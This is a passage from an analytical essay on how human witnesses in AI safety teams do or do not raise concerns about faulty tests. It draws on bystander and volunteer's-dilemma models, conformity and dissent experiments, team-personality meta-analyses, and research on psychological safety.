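Selection reduces rare acts by a larger proportion than common ones. At an r of -0.1, it removes about a sixth of the people who would speak to their manager but nearly a third of those who would do the rare act, because they come from the far end of the bell curve, where a small shift removes a larger share of people. The proportional loss is also larger if a manager acts only when at least three of the five witnesses object. The chance that at least three object falls by about a third, from 16% to 11%. A team of agreeable people might therefore still produce plenty of first warnings but lose many of the joint objections needed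 to persuade a stubborn manager.

### Uneven teams

So far we have assumed that every witness is equally likely to speak, but real colleagues differ. If five people each have a 20% chance of speaking, someone speaks 67% of the time. If four of them have a 10% chance and the fifth has a 60% chance, the average is still 20%, but someone speaks 74% of the time. The chance that everyone stays silent is the product of each person's chance of silence, and for a given average that product is largest when everyone's chance is the same. This is why the one outspoken person raises the group's chance of speaking by more than the four quieter people lower it.

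The uneven team depends heavily on that person. If she leaves and the company replaces her with another 10% person, the chance of a warning drops from 74% to 41%. On the even team, the chance would drop only from 67% to 63% if a 10% person replaced one of the members.

Hiring for agreeableness would hardly reduce the differences in how readily team members speak up. If agreeableness and readiness to speak up have a correlation of -0.1, it narrows the spread of readiness by less than half a percent, because nearly all the differences in readiness come from other things. The company would still hire some very outspoken people, most of them agreeable. It could lose far more warnings by driving out people who have objected, because that removes the outspoken ones directly.

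### Leaving it to someone else

The formula assumes that each witness ignores what the others might do. In practice, each may leave the warning to someone else. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this problem as a game. Everyone benefits if at least one person acts, but whoever acts ends up worse off than those who don't, and the players must decide without consulting each other.

Suppose that a researcher who speaks up loses a quarter of what she gains when the manager hears of the problem. If she speaks, she is certain to get three-quarters of the benefit. If she stays silent, she gets all of it when someone else speaks and nothing otherwise. She therefore does better to stay silent if the chance that someone else speaks is above 75%, and to speak if it is below. The researchers are in equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing her behaviour, when each faces a chance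 of exactly a quarter that all her colleagues stay silent. If c is the share of the benefit lost by speaking, each of n witnesses then stays silent with chance c^(1/(n-1)), and all of them do so with chance c^(n/(n-1)).

| Witnesses | Each one speaks | Nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |

Adding witnesses makes total silence more likely, whereas it would make silence less likely if they were independent. In very large groups, the chance of silence approaches 25%. Dispositions matter because they affect how unpleasant it is to speak. If five witnesses dislike conflict so much that the unpleasantness of speaking offsets a third of the benefit instead of a quarter, the chance that nobody speaks rises from 18% to 25%.

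Diekmann considered a solution he called superrationality, in which each player chooses the policy that would be best if everyone followed it. With ten witnesses and the same personal loss from speaking up, each would speak up about 34% of the time, and all would be silent less than 2% of the time. But this isn't stable, since anyone who expected the others to follow the policy would do better to keep quiet. A more practical solution is to let the witnesses talk to each other first. Five researchers who discuss the scoring error over lunch can agree on who will tell the manager.

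In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that people in larger groups volunteered less often, as the theory predicts, but that larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer at all, contrary to the theory. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), this is the usual result in experiments. Goeree and colleagues could explain it by assuming that people's choices are partly random. They also found that some people volunteered much more often than others.

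*The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) also explains its results by differences between people. In the experiment, participants watched another person lose money and could pay a fixed cost to stop the loss. Participants who were alone mostly helped at once, while those in groups of two or four waited, probably hoping that someone else would pay. Yet the person losing money got help sooner, and more often, from the larger groups. About 30% of participants never helped anyone, and a large group is less likely to consist entirely of such people.

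### Willing and unwilling witnesses

In the companion paper *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, Campos-Mercade (2020) asked how the mix of people affects the outcome. The model divides people into those who care enough about a problem to accept the burden of acting and those who don't. Everyone knows how common each kind is, but not which kind their colleagues are.

Imagine a case with five witnesses, where the downside of speaking up is a quarter as large as the benefit of a warning. If 20% of the staff are willing to speak, every willing witness does, because she can't count on anyone else, and the manager gets a warning 67% of the time. Once more than about 29% are willing, they begin to rely on each other, and the chance of a warning stays at 82% however many more willing people the company hires. If 90% were willing, a lone witness would speak 90% of the time because she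 would have nobody to rely on, so the manager would be more likely to get a warning with one witness than with five.

If people behaved like this, a hiring policy could halve the number of willing researchers at a company that had many, without changing the chance that a problem seen by five people was raised. The chance would fall only for problems that a single person had seen. Such problems may be fairly common in AI safety, since a researcher may be the only one who has looked closely at a particular test.

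To test the idea, Campos-Mercade gave people in groups of one to three €10 each. Any of them could pay €3 to ensure that another participant, who had nothing, received €5. After learning who was willing to pay when alone, Campos-Mercade sorted people into pools in which most members were willing or most were not. Willing people paid less often in groups drawn from the mostly willing pool. In that pool, one person alone was more likely to help than a group was, and the reverse was true in the mostly unwilling pool.

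A similar pattern appears in 80 earlier studies of bystanders. A group was more likely to help than a lone bystander in 48 of them, and less likely in 32. The lone bystander became the more likely to help when about 80% of people would help if they were alone. Most surveys find that far fewer than 80% of witnesses report wrongdoing, so in most workplaces it is probably more likely to be reported if several people witness it than if only one does.

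*Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo, Grimm and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which a second witness made a warning less likely. One player divided a pot of money among others, and only some of them knew how large it was. These insiders could tell the rest. When only one insider could reveal the size of the pot, close to 60% did so. When a second insider could also reveal it and neither stood to gain, the share fell to 20%. If two insiders each have an independent 20% chance of speaking, the others are warned only 36% of the time. The drop didn't occur when the insiders had a selfish reason to speak.

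People at work show some of the same reluctance. Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019), in *The voice bystander effect*, proposed that managers can remain ignorant of a problem precisely because all their staff know about it. They surveyed 132 employees of a large electronics company and their managers, then ran experiments with 163 students and 440 working adults (Maryland Smith Research, 2019). In all three studies, people were less willing to raise a problem if they thought others knew about it too, even after the researchers accounted for whether people felt safe speaking up and thought it would help.

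Other workers seem to volunteer at about the same rate however many colleagues they have. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, hired more than 2,000 people online to identify hate speech in comments. Everyone in a team received a bonus if at least one member volunteered to rate a second batch. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. Team size began to matter when the researchers told workers that the extra ratings would serve no purpose. Safety researchers presumably think their work has a purpose, so the size of their team may not affect whether they raise a problem. But unlike rating a few more comments, raising a problem risks annoying one's manager.

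A mixed team may also find it easier to settle who should act. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, had groups decide who would pay to punish someone who had broken a norm. When everyone's cost was the same, people in larger groups were less likely to punish. When one member could punish more cheaply, the groups tended to leave it to that person without discussion. Members of a safety team may similarly leave it to a blunt colleague who doesn't mind arguments to raise problems. They may then get out of the habit of speaking up, and keep waiting for someone else to do it for a while after she has left.

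### Waiting for someone to go first

Colleagues can also make each other more willing to speak up. A researcher who would never be the first to criticise a launch may be willing to be the third. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes people by their threshold, the number of others who must act before they will. This researcher has a threshold of 2, while someone with a threshold of 0 would speak up without waiting for anyone else.

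His example was a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and the others follow in turn until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end with one broken window. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would probably describe the first as a mob and the second as respectable citizens watching a troublemaker.

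The same thing can happen on a team of five with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. All five will end up objecting to the faulty test. But if the person with a threshold of 0 leaves and the company replaces her with someone who needs one colleague to object first, nobody will object, even though the other four members are the same. An observer might conclude that the whole team was timid or didn't care.

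Only people with a threshold of 0 will give the first warning. If they make up 20% of the people a company hires, a random team of five has a 33% chance of including none of them. The original formula still applies, with p as the share of people who would go first. Everyone else's threshold affects how many people back up the warning, which matters if the manager tends to dismiss a lone critic.

A group's average threshold is a poor predictor of what the group will do. Granovetter also considered crowds of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people riot if the standard deviation is just under 12.2, and nearly everyone does if it is just over. A hiring policy that slightly changed how much people differ could therefore have a large effect or none, and it would be hard to predict which.

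Real people sometimes act before their threshold is reached or fail to act once it is. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, added a little of this randomness to Granovetter's model. In crowds of 100 with the same critical spread, someone usually filled the gap between thresholds by chance, and eventually everyone joined in. Groups of ten remained almost as unpredictable as before, because they have larger gaps and fewer people who might fill them by chance. Most safety teams are presumably closer in size to the groups of ten.

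There is some evidence that speaking up spreads in this way at work. In the diary study and the experiment in *Every voice has its bright and dark sides*, people who saw a co-worker speak up felt inspired and spoke up more themselves. This is compatible with the finding by Hussain and colleagues, because knowing that a colleague has seen a problem gives a researcher a reason to leave it to him, but hearing him raise it makes it easier for her to add her own view. A team is in the worst position when everyone knows about the faulty test and nobody has mentioned it, since each person has a reason to wait and hasn't been encouraged by hearing someone else speak up.

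Speaking up together may also be safer. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (Amir, Machowska and Tian, 2025) changes Diekmann's game so that each volunteer's loss falls steeply as others join. If the loss is small enough to begin with, larger groups become more rather than less likely to act. The 394 OpenAI employees who signed the July letter were probably relying on a similar effect.

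### Which assumption matters most?

The assumption that witnesses decide independently matters most. If each of five researchers has a 50% chance of speaking in ordinary weeks and a 10% chance in weeks when managers are impatient to launch, and the two kinds of week are equally common, each researcher's average chance is still 30%. The chance that at least one speaks is 97% in an ordinary week and 41% before a launch, or 69% overall. In the extreme case, all five respond to the same thing, such as the manager's mood, and either all speak or all stay silent. The chance that someone speaks is then 30%, the same as with one witness.

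| Five witnesses, starting at 30% each | Someone speaks |
|---|---|
| Independent | 83% |
| Independent, hired for agreeableness, r = -0.1 | 77% |
| Independent, hired for agreeableness, r = -0.3 | 59% |
| All at 50% in some weeks and 10% in others | 69% |
| All speak or all stay silent | 30% |

A bad week that affects the whole team prevents more than twice as many warnings as hiring for agreeableness does at a correlation of -0.1. A warning is more likely when team members differ in how readily they speak up, as the example of the outspoken colleague showed, but less likely when the whole team's readiness varies from week to week, because in a bad week everyone goes quiet at once.

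Research on agreeableness has mostly looked at people one at a time, so it doesn't show whether agreeable people are more inclined to wait for someone else to speak first. They might be, even if they speak up as often as others on average. A team of five such people could then be much quieter than the table suggests, even if r is 0. A study could test this by measuring agreeableness and then varying whether people see a colleague speak first.

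### False alarms

More warnings aren't always better, because a manager has to decide which ones to believe. Suppose researchers look into 1,000 odd test results, of which 50 (5%) are real faults and 950 are harmless. A researcher who is quick to warn flags 60% of the real faults and 30% of the harmless results, which makes 30 correct warnings and 285 false ones. Only about 10% of her warnings (30 out of 315) are correct.

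A second researcher flags 20% of the real faults and 2% of the harmless results, giving 10 correct warnings and 19 false ones. Each of his warnings has about a 34% chance of being correct. A manager with time for only a few investigations would be right to take his warnings more seriously, although he misses four out of five faults.

His reluctance alone doesn't explain this, because he is also better at telling faults from harmless results. Suppose the first researcher became as reluctant as he is, while her judgement stayed the same. If the strength of the evidence she sees follows a bell curve for both kinds of result, she would flag 20% of the real faults and about 5% of the harmless results, and her warnings would be right about 17% of the time. Keeping quiet more often makes a person somewhat more credible, but in this example better judgement has a larger effect. There is no good reason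 to assume that agreeable researchers have better judgement than blunt ones.

The first formula also applies to false alarms. If five people like the quick researcher look at every result independently, together they will flag 99% of the real faults, but also 83% of the harmless results. A manager who hears that at least one of them is worried should then raise the chance of a real fault only from 5% to 6%. Five people like the reluctant researcher would flag 67% of the real faults and 10% of the harmless results, so a warning would raise that chance from 5% to 27%.

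Which team is better depends on how long it takes to check a warning and how much harm a missed fault could do. If a check takes ten minutes and a missed fault could hurt thousands of people, the manager should want the researchers who are quick to raise warnings, and should check every one. If each check delays a launch by a week, he will probably start to ignore their warnings, including the correct ones.

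With a mixed team, he can also have the quick researcher and the reluctant one judge a result independently. If both flag it, the chance that the problem is real is about 51%. This works only if he hasn't told the reluctant researcher what the quick one thinks, and if the reluctant one isn't agreeing just to be polite.

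## What do experiments show about dissenters in teams?

A single dissenter can improve a group's decisions, even if the dissenter is wrong. The evidence comes mainly from experiments in which students spent an hour or two on a task. Workplace teams seem to benefit from agreeable members, and one very disagreeable member seems to harm them. These findings can both be true because an agreeable person can still disagree about a test result.

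### One ally

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked participants which of three lines was as long as a reference line. The answer was easy to see, but everyone else in the room worked for Asch, and on some trials they all gave the same wrong answer aloud. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that his 123 participants gave wrong answers on 36.8% of these trials.

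Around three-quarters of the participants in Asch's conformity experiments went along with the group at least once, but some never did. People often cite the experiments as proof that we follow the crowd. *Manufacturing Pessimism* objects that about two-thirds of the answers were independent.

People find it much easier to disagree with a group when they have one ally. Asch reported in 1955 that participants made about a quarter as many errors when one other person gave the right answer. A dissenter who is wrong can also help. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth says that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, and that anyone who challenges it "actually liberates people". So a researcher who doubts a safety test for a bad reason may make it easier for a colleague who has noticed the real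 fault to mention it.

Franzen and Mader repeated the basic experiment, without an ally, on 210 students in Bern. The error rate was 33%, but 25% among students who earned a Swiss franc for each correct answer. An earlier meta-analysis of 44 close replications found an average error rate of 25%.

Rewards for accuracy may increase conformity when judgements are hard. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Baron and colleagues in which 90 people tried to identify someone they had seen, after two others had agreed on a wrong answer. The chance of a $20 prize cut conformity by about half when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard, perhaps because people who are unsure treat other people's answers as evidence. Judging whether a safety test is sound is more like the hard task, so caring a great deal about getting it right may lead a researcher to defer to her colleagues.

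Agreeable students in Bern were not clearly more likely to conform, but the questionnaire had only two items on agreeableness. In an earlier experiment by Kosloff and colleagues, 102 female students rated unfunny cartoons in public, and the more agreeable ones conformed more. Pretending to find a cartoon funny is a harmless courtesy, so this may be weak evidence about whether agreeable people would endorse a bad test.

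### Sincere and assigned dissent

Nemeth tested whether telling someone to object works as well as sincere disagreement. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes the experiment. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and learned that two others agreed with her on a low amount. A fourth person, B, either agreed too or argued for a high amount. When B argued for a high amount, some participants believed that B meant it, while others knew that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B gave both groups the same arguments, which the experimenters had written in advance.

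Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted these, separating the participants' own ideas from paraphrases of what others had said. Sincere dissent led people to consider other views, while the devil's advocate mostly led them to think of more reasons for what they already believed. A later experiment counted the solutions people produced and judged their quality. Sincere dissent did better again, even when participants knew that the devil's advocate really held the view she argued for.

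Nemeth's explanation is that you can't really argue with someone who is playing a role. A devil's advocate will keep objecting whatever you say, so you have less reason to work out whether she is right.

These experiments measured what individuals thought, not what groups decided. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) cites reviews in which devil's advocacy did improve group decisions, so an assigned objector is probably better than none. An agreeable researcher may find it easier to object when it is her job, but her colleagues may then think less hard about what she says.

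### When nobody has all the evidence

Suppose three researchers are deciding whether a model is ready for release. All three know the same four reassuring results, and each also knows two worrying results that the others haven't seen. Each researcher therefore sees four reasons to release the model and two reasons not to, although the team as a whole has four reasons for and six against.

In what psychologists call a hidden profile, a team will make the right decision only if its members tell each other what they alone know. But groups tend to spend their time discussing what everyone already knows, and people tend to mention facts that support the option they prefer.

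Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked 135 groups of three students to choose a pilot for an airline from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and the others each had four good and six bad. In most groups, each student saw only part of this information, which made the three weaker candidates look better than the best one.

The students first chose a candidate privately. The experimenters then formed some groups whose members all preferred the same weak candidate and others whose members disagreed. For comparison, 19 groups received all the information from the start.

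| Before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same weak candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Disagreed, but nobody preferred the best candidate | 46 | 26% |
| Disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 42 | 62% |
| Everyone had all the information | 19 | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when everyone was wrong, probably because it made the students talk more. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the information, compared with about 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. One group that agreed mentioned no facts, because its members stopped once they found that they liked the same candidate. It made no difference whether one student disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with each other.

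The benefit of a dissenter who is also wrong is uncertain. The measured gain was 19 percentage points, but with this many groups the true gain could plausibly be from 3 to 35. In the first experiment on the question, by Stasser and Titus in 1985, groups given information meant to divide them did no better than the others (12% chose the best option, against 24%). Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think this was partly because the information often failed to produce disagreement.

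The larger benefit of a dissenter who is right is also somewhat uncertain, because the experimenters couldn't choose which students would prefer the best candidate. The students who preferred that candidate despite the misleading information may have been unusually good judges or unusually persuasive.

The students disagreed because they had seen or valued different facts, not because they were disagreeable. They had little reason to hide their disagreement, since the experimenters had told them that one candidate was clearly the best. An agreeable safety team could benefit in the same way if its members formed their opinions separately and then stated them honestly.

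### Supervisors rate agreeable teams highly

*Personality and Team Performance* (Peeters, van Tuijl and colleagues, 2006) combined studies in which team members' Big Five traits were measured and a supervisor or instructor rated the team's work. Across 497 teams, those with more agreeable members tended to get better ratings (r = 0.24). If half of all teams were agreeable and half got good ratings, this correlation would mean that 62% of the agreeable teams and 38% of the others got good ratings.

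The link was much stronger in professional teams (0.51) and absent in student teams (0.02). Most of the professionals had worked together for one to three years, and the students for between an hour and a few months. Kindness and patience may matter more when people work together for years. But the professionals also did different work, such as customer service, manufacturing and laying underground cables, so Peeters and colleagues couldn't tell which difference explained the result.

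The figure for professionals comes from at most five samples and is corrected for imperfect measurement, which makes correlations larger. Lim, Bentley and colleagues (2023), in *Kill chaos with kindness*, read the literature differently, describing the link between agreeableness and team performance as non-significant and highly variable. In their own computer model, agreeableness helped teams when conditions were uncertain.

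A team's performance may depend most on its least agreeable member. Bell's meta-analysis, *Deep-level composition variables as predictors of team performance* (2007), found that this person's agreeableness strongly predicted team performance in field studies, but that personality made almost no difference in laboratory studies. *Personality in teams*, which studied American drilling teams and Dutch student teams, also found that teams did better when their least agreeable member was more agreeable. One hostile person can make everyone else reluctant to cooperate, and it may be hard for one kind person to undo that.

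Mixing agreeable and disagreeable people also seems to hurt teams. Peeters and colleagues found that teams with a wider spread in agreeableness got slightly worse ratings (-0.12). *Are Creative Teams More Effective When Their Members Vary*, published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports signs of a vicious cycle in mixed creative teams, in which members took disagreements about the work personally, became less receptive to each other's input and then disagreed more. Teams of mostly disagreeable people may do better than mixed ones.

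In the earlier calculation, having one outspoken colleague made a warning more likely. These findings don't rule out hiring such a person, because someone outspoken can be as agreeable as everyone else.

The ratings are a poor measure of whether a team finds faults, because they mostly covered areas such as quality, quantity, planning and communication. If one safety team finds a fault and delays a launch by a month, while another misses it and finishes on time, the second team might well get the better rating, at least until the fault it missed is discovered. Agreeable teams could owe part of their good ratings to bringing their supervisors less bad news.

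### How an agreeable team could find more faults

An agreeable team could also uncover more problems, because its members share their doubts and listen to each other. Suppose a researcher thinks that a safety score looks too good but can't say why. She will probably keep this to herself if her colleagues attack weak arguments. If they ask her what seems odd, one of them might remember a dangerous answer that the scoring program had marked as harmless, and together they would find an error that neither could have proved alone.

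In *Team Players and Collective Performance*, Bradley, Baur and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned students to teams of about five and followed 107 of these teams for four months. Students reported in a questionnaire whether they talked about improvements they had noticed or kept their ideas to themselves, which is close to a measure of promotive voice. Late in the course, the more agreeable teams reported sharing more ideas (r = 0.26).

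This result differs from the laboratory experiment by LePine and Van Dyne, in which agreeable students spoke up less. Bradley's students had months to get used to one another, which may have made speaking up less awkward. But they rated themselves, and the study averaged the answers within each team, so we can't tell whether agreeable people drew ideas out of their teammates, had more to say themselves, or only thought they did. The questions were also about ideas rather than warnings.

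A fairly small effect of this kind would offset agreeable people's reluctance to speak. In the earlier example with a correlation of -0.1, hiring for agreeableness cut each witness's chance of speaking from 30% to 25%. If working with agreeable colleagues raised each person's chance by five percentage points, the loss would disappear. Bradley and colleagues did not measure this, but their result makes it plausible.

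Agreeable teams shared more ideas, and teams that shared more ideas did better on their final project (0.25), but agreeableness itself was unrelated to the project's quality (-0.02). Agreeableness helped only teams that worked mostly face to face. Among teams that relied on email and phone calls, the more agreeable ones tended to do worse. Writing may help a polite researcher refuse her manager, but a hesitant colleague may need to see that others are receptive before she continues.

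Agreeable people also risk agreeing too soon, like the students who stopped talking once they discovered that they liked the same candidate. Whether an agreeable safety team finds more faults probably depends on how its members respond when someone sounds doubtful. They may learn something if they are curious about the doubt, but if they mainly want to reassure the doubter, that person may drop it.

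### Arguments about the work

Teams that argue about their work do slightly worse on average, although the experiment with the pilots might suggest the opposite. *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, by Yuan, Yin and Sun, combined results from about 200 samples of teams and found a correlation of -0.09 between disagreement about the work and performance. The correlation was -0.28 for personal conflict and -0.38 for struggles over status.

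The correlation between disagreement about the work and team performance varies widely. Yuan and colleagues estimate that it lies between -0.48 and 0.30 in 80% of settings, so such disagreement goes with much worse performance in some teams and better performance in others. Earlier meta-analyses found average correlations of -0.23 (2003) and almost exactly zero (2012).

The correlation between arguing about the work and team performance was more negative where those arguments went together with personal conflict. It was less negative when researchers measured the quality of a team's decisions than when they measured its general effectiveness. This partly explains why the field studies and the experiments differ, since Schulz-Hardt and colleagues measured only decisions and their students had no time to develop grudges. Poor performance may also cause arguments, because a team whose project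 is failing has more to argue about.

If disagreement does harm mainly when it becomes personal, agreeable people may be well suited to it. An agreeable researcher may be slower to call a colleague's test worthless, but he may also be less likely to stop speaking to a colleague who calls his test worthless.

### Whose warnings managers accept

Burris (2012), in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, compared people who spoke up to change existing practices with people who spoke up to defend them. Managers saw the challengers as worse performers and were less willing to adopt their ideas.

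The Institute for Public Relations' *Topic* describes the three studies behind this result. The first surveyed 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors. In the second, 45 business students and professionals played a manager and read about an employee who spoke up. They considered the challenger less loyal and more threatening. In the third, 51 teams of four students planned supplies for a small chain of bookshops, and challengers again got lower ratings and less support for their suggestions.

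Burris compared people who challenged existing policy with people who defended it, so his results don't show that silence helps an employee. A silent employee might get a worse rating than either group. His definition of a challenge also covers proposals for improvement, which are probably easier to accept than a warning that a launch must wait.

How a manager responds also depends on who is speaking and how. SIOP's *The Bridge Connecting Science and Practice*, a review for organisational psychologists, reports that managers respond better to employees who are expert, credible or of high status. It cites Whiting and colleagues (2012) for the finding on expertise. In laboratory experiments, people's ratings of a speaker also depended on the message, such as whether she offered a solution, and the setting, such as whether people in that workplace normally speak up. Both affected ratings largely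 by changing how much people liked her and whether they thought she meant well.

According to SIOP, managers are more likely to endorse an idea when the employee is respectful, friendly and humble. This could favour agreeable researchers. Suppose an agreeable researcher has a 25% chance of raising a problem, and her manager accepts half of her warnings. A blunt colleague has a 30% chance of raising it, but the manager accepts only 40% of his. The chance that the problem is both raised and accepted is 12.5% for the agreeable researcher and 12% for the blunt one, so being better received can make up for being slightly less likely to speak. But the manager may not recognise a very gentle warning as a warning.

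A good relationship with a manager may not be enough to make employees speak up about problems. University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships, study shows* describes research on prohibitive voice that observed both employees and managers. The researchers expected employees with a strong relationship to their manager to give more warnings, and managers to be more receptive to them. "Neither was true," one of them said. In the meta-analysis by Chamberlin and colleagues, a good relationship with a supervisor was associated with more voice, but that may have been mostly suggestions rather than warnings. An employee who is close to her manager risks their friendship by telling him that his plan is unsafe.

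### From an afternoon to several months

Short experiments probably exaggerate the benefits of dissent. The students who chose a pilot finished in about 100 minutes, had no manager to displease and knew that a right answer existed. A safety researcher often doesn't know whether there is a right answer, and if she delays a launch, she has to keep working with the colleagues she disappointed.

The experiments probably also understate the value of agreeableness. It was unrelated to performance in Peeters's student teams and in Bell's laboratory studies, but it mattered in working teams. An employer who knew only the laboratory results might hire a brilliant but hostile critic and later find that nobody wanted to work with him.

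It is harder to say whether pressure to conform grows or shrinks as people get to know each other. Asch's participants and those in Bern were strangers to the rest of their groups. Franzen and Mader suggest that the pressure might be stronger among friends, or that friends might find dissent more acceptable. If a researcher objects every week, her colleagues may also learn over time that she is usually right, or learn to ignore her, and an experiment with a single meeting can't show which.

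None of these studies followed professional research groups, let alone AI safety teams. The closest match in the meta-analysis by Peeters and colleagues is a sample of 28 student teams that spent three months on a research project.

Engineers are probably a better comparison than drilling crews or restaurant managers. In 42 groups of engineers at a large chemical company, members spoke up more when their group shared favourable beliefs about speaking up. This held after accounting for how satisfied each engineer was and how strongly they identified with the group. Engineers who identified strongly with their group also spoke up more, and this link was stronger where the group's beliefs were favourable.

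## Is it better to hire differently or to make speaking up safer?

A company that wants more warnings from its safety team will probably gain more by making it safer to speak up than by hiring people with different personalities. It can do both, but hiring differently changes only who joins, while better conditions can affect everyone already there. The comparison is rough, because nearly all the evidence comes from outside AI and much of it is correlational.

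### Which trait would an employer hire for?

Avoiding agreeable applicants would achieve little, since agreeable witnesses in Fischer's studies were about as likely as others to report wrongdoing. Selecting for conscientiousness is more promising. The differences Fischer found between whistleblowers and silent witnesses convert to correlations of about 0.12 to 0.30 between conscientiousness and readiness to report. The same conversion gives almost 0 to 0.38 for honesty-humility, so an employer could be less sure that selecting for it would help.

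Suppose a company hires the most conscientious 20% of its applicants, and the true correlation between conscientiousness and speaking up is 0.2. If the average applicant has a 30% chance of raising a problem, one of these hires has about a 40% chance. With five independent witnesses, the chance that at least one speaks up rises from 83% to 92%.

The company would probably get only part of this gain, because job applicants, unlike Fischer's volunteers, have a reason to lie about themselves. Viswesvaran and Ones (1999) found in *Meta-Analyses of Fakability Estimates* that people trying to make a good impression could raise their Big Five scores by about half a standard deviation or more. This can change who gets hired, because some applicants are more willing to exaggerate than others. A test of honesty-humility is especially vulnerable, since the least honest applicants have the fewest qualms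 about claiming to be honest. If faking made the questionnaire half as accurate, the chance of a warning would rise only to 88%.

The law also limits what an employer can test. US employers may not give applicants a medical examination before offering them a job, and in 2005 a federal appeals court ruled that the MMPI, a personality test, counted as one because it can reveal mental illness. An ordinary questionnaire about conscientiousness shouldn't have this problem. But US law also restricts tests that disproportionately exclude women, unless the employer can show that they are relevant to the job. Women tend to score higher than men on agreeableness, so a company that rejected agreeable applicants would turn away a larger share of women, and it would struggle to show that the test was relevant to the job because agreeableness predicts so little.

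Hiring for bluntness has other drawbacks. Someone can be rude to colleagues and still say nothing about a faulty test, and Bell found that working teams did worse when their least agreeable member was more disagreeable. If an abrasive colleague gives no more warnings than anyone else but makes others reluctant to share half-formed doubts, the team ends up with fewer warnings. Conscientious people are probably easier to work with, but they gave stronger shocks in the French game show, so some of them might also follow an order to approve a bad test. And a company that chooses one applicant in five for personality has less freedom to choose for skill, which matters because a researcher who doesn't understand a test can't warn anyone about it.

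### Psychological safety

In 1999, the management scholar Amy Edmondson defined psychological safety as a belief shared by a whole team, and she later distinguished it from trust. A researcher trusts her colleagues if she gives them the benefit of the doubt, and feels psychologically safe if she expects them to give it to her.

Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Safety*, combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 people and nearly 5,000 groups. Employees who felt safer spoke up more (r = 0.27, from eight samples) and shared more information (r = 0.42). If half of all employees felt safe and half spoke up, a correlation of 0.27 would mean that about 64% of those who felt safe spoke up, compared with 36% of the others. The link may be stronger for warnings, since Liang and colleagues found that psychological safety was the best predictor of warnings. Groups that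 felt safer also shared more information (r = 0.41), which matters when each member of a team has seen a different worrying result.

Frazier and colleagues also compared psychological safety with personality as predictors of helpful behaviour beyond a person's assigned tasks, including voice. Psychological safety explained 7% of the variation on top of proactive personality, while proactive personality explained 4% on top of psychological safety. In the same comparison with emotional stability, psychological safety added 11% and emotional stability added 1%. They did not include conscientiousness, the trait an employer would be most likely to hire for.

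These figures may exaggerate how much feeling safe matters. Feeling safe had a correlation of 0.40 with job performance when someone judged the performance, but only 0.07 when researchers measured it objectively. Published studies also found stronger links with performance and helpful behaviour than unpublished ones did. Employees who speak up without coming to harm may conclude that it is safe, so speaking up may cause the feeling of safety as well as result from it.

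The table compares the two remedies when there are five independent witnesses. It uses an assumed correlation of 0.2 between conscientiousness and readiness to speak up, and treats the link between safety and speaking up as entirely causal.

| Change | One witness speaks | At least one of five speaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 83% |
| Whole team hired for conscientiousness | 40% | 92% |
| The same, with a questionnaire half as accurate | 35% | 88% |
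| Team feels safer by half a standard deviation | 35% | 88% |
| Team feels safer by one standard deviation | 40% | 92% |

An improvement of one standard deviation would be large enough to make the average member feel safer than 84% of employees do now, and it isn't clear that a company could achieve this. But half that improvement would match the effect of the hiring policy with the less accurate questionnaire, and it could take effect sooner. If only one of the five members is new, hiring her for conscientiousness raises the chance of a warning only to about 86%, even if nobody fakes the questionnaire.

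Improving conditions helps most in the weeks when people are afraid to speak up. In an earlier example, five researchers each had a 50% chance of speaking up in ordinary weeks and a 10% chance when managers were impatient to launch, so someone spoke up 69% of the time overall. Raising the 10% chance to 20% would increase this to 82%. Raising the 50% chance to 60% would increase it only to 70%, because someone already speaks up in nearly every ordinary week.

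Employees tended to feel safer if they had supportive colleagues (0.50), knew clearly what their job required (0.48) and had a good relationship with their leader (0.37). Clarity is probably the easiest of these to provide. A manager can put the duty to criticise each test in writing, which should also make dispositions matter less, as in the study by Kakkar and colleagues. The main side effect would be more false alarms, which someone would have to check.

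### Unspoken rules

Even a manager who welcomes criticism may not hear it, because people bring beliefs about the risks of speaking up from earlier jobs, or even from home and school. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) used interviews and surveys to identify five of these beliefs, which employees rarely discuss or test.

- Criticising a practice will offend the boss, who probably helped to create it.
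- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- You shouldn't go over your boss's head.
- You shouldn't embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will damage your career.

Employees who held these beliefs more strongly tended to stay silent more. The beliefs are sometimes right, since Burris found that managers tend to give challengers worse ratings. But people may also apply them to a manager who would have been glad to listen.

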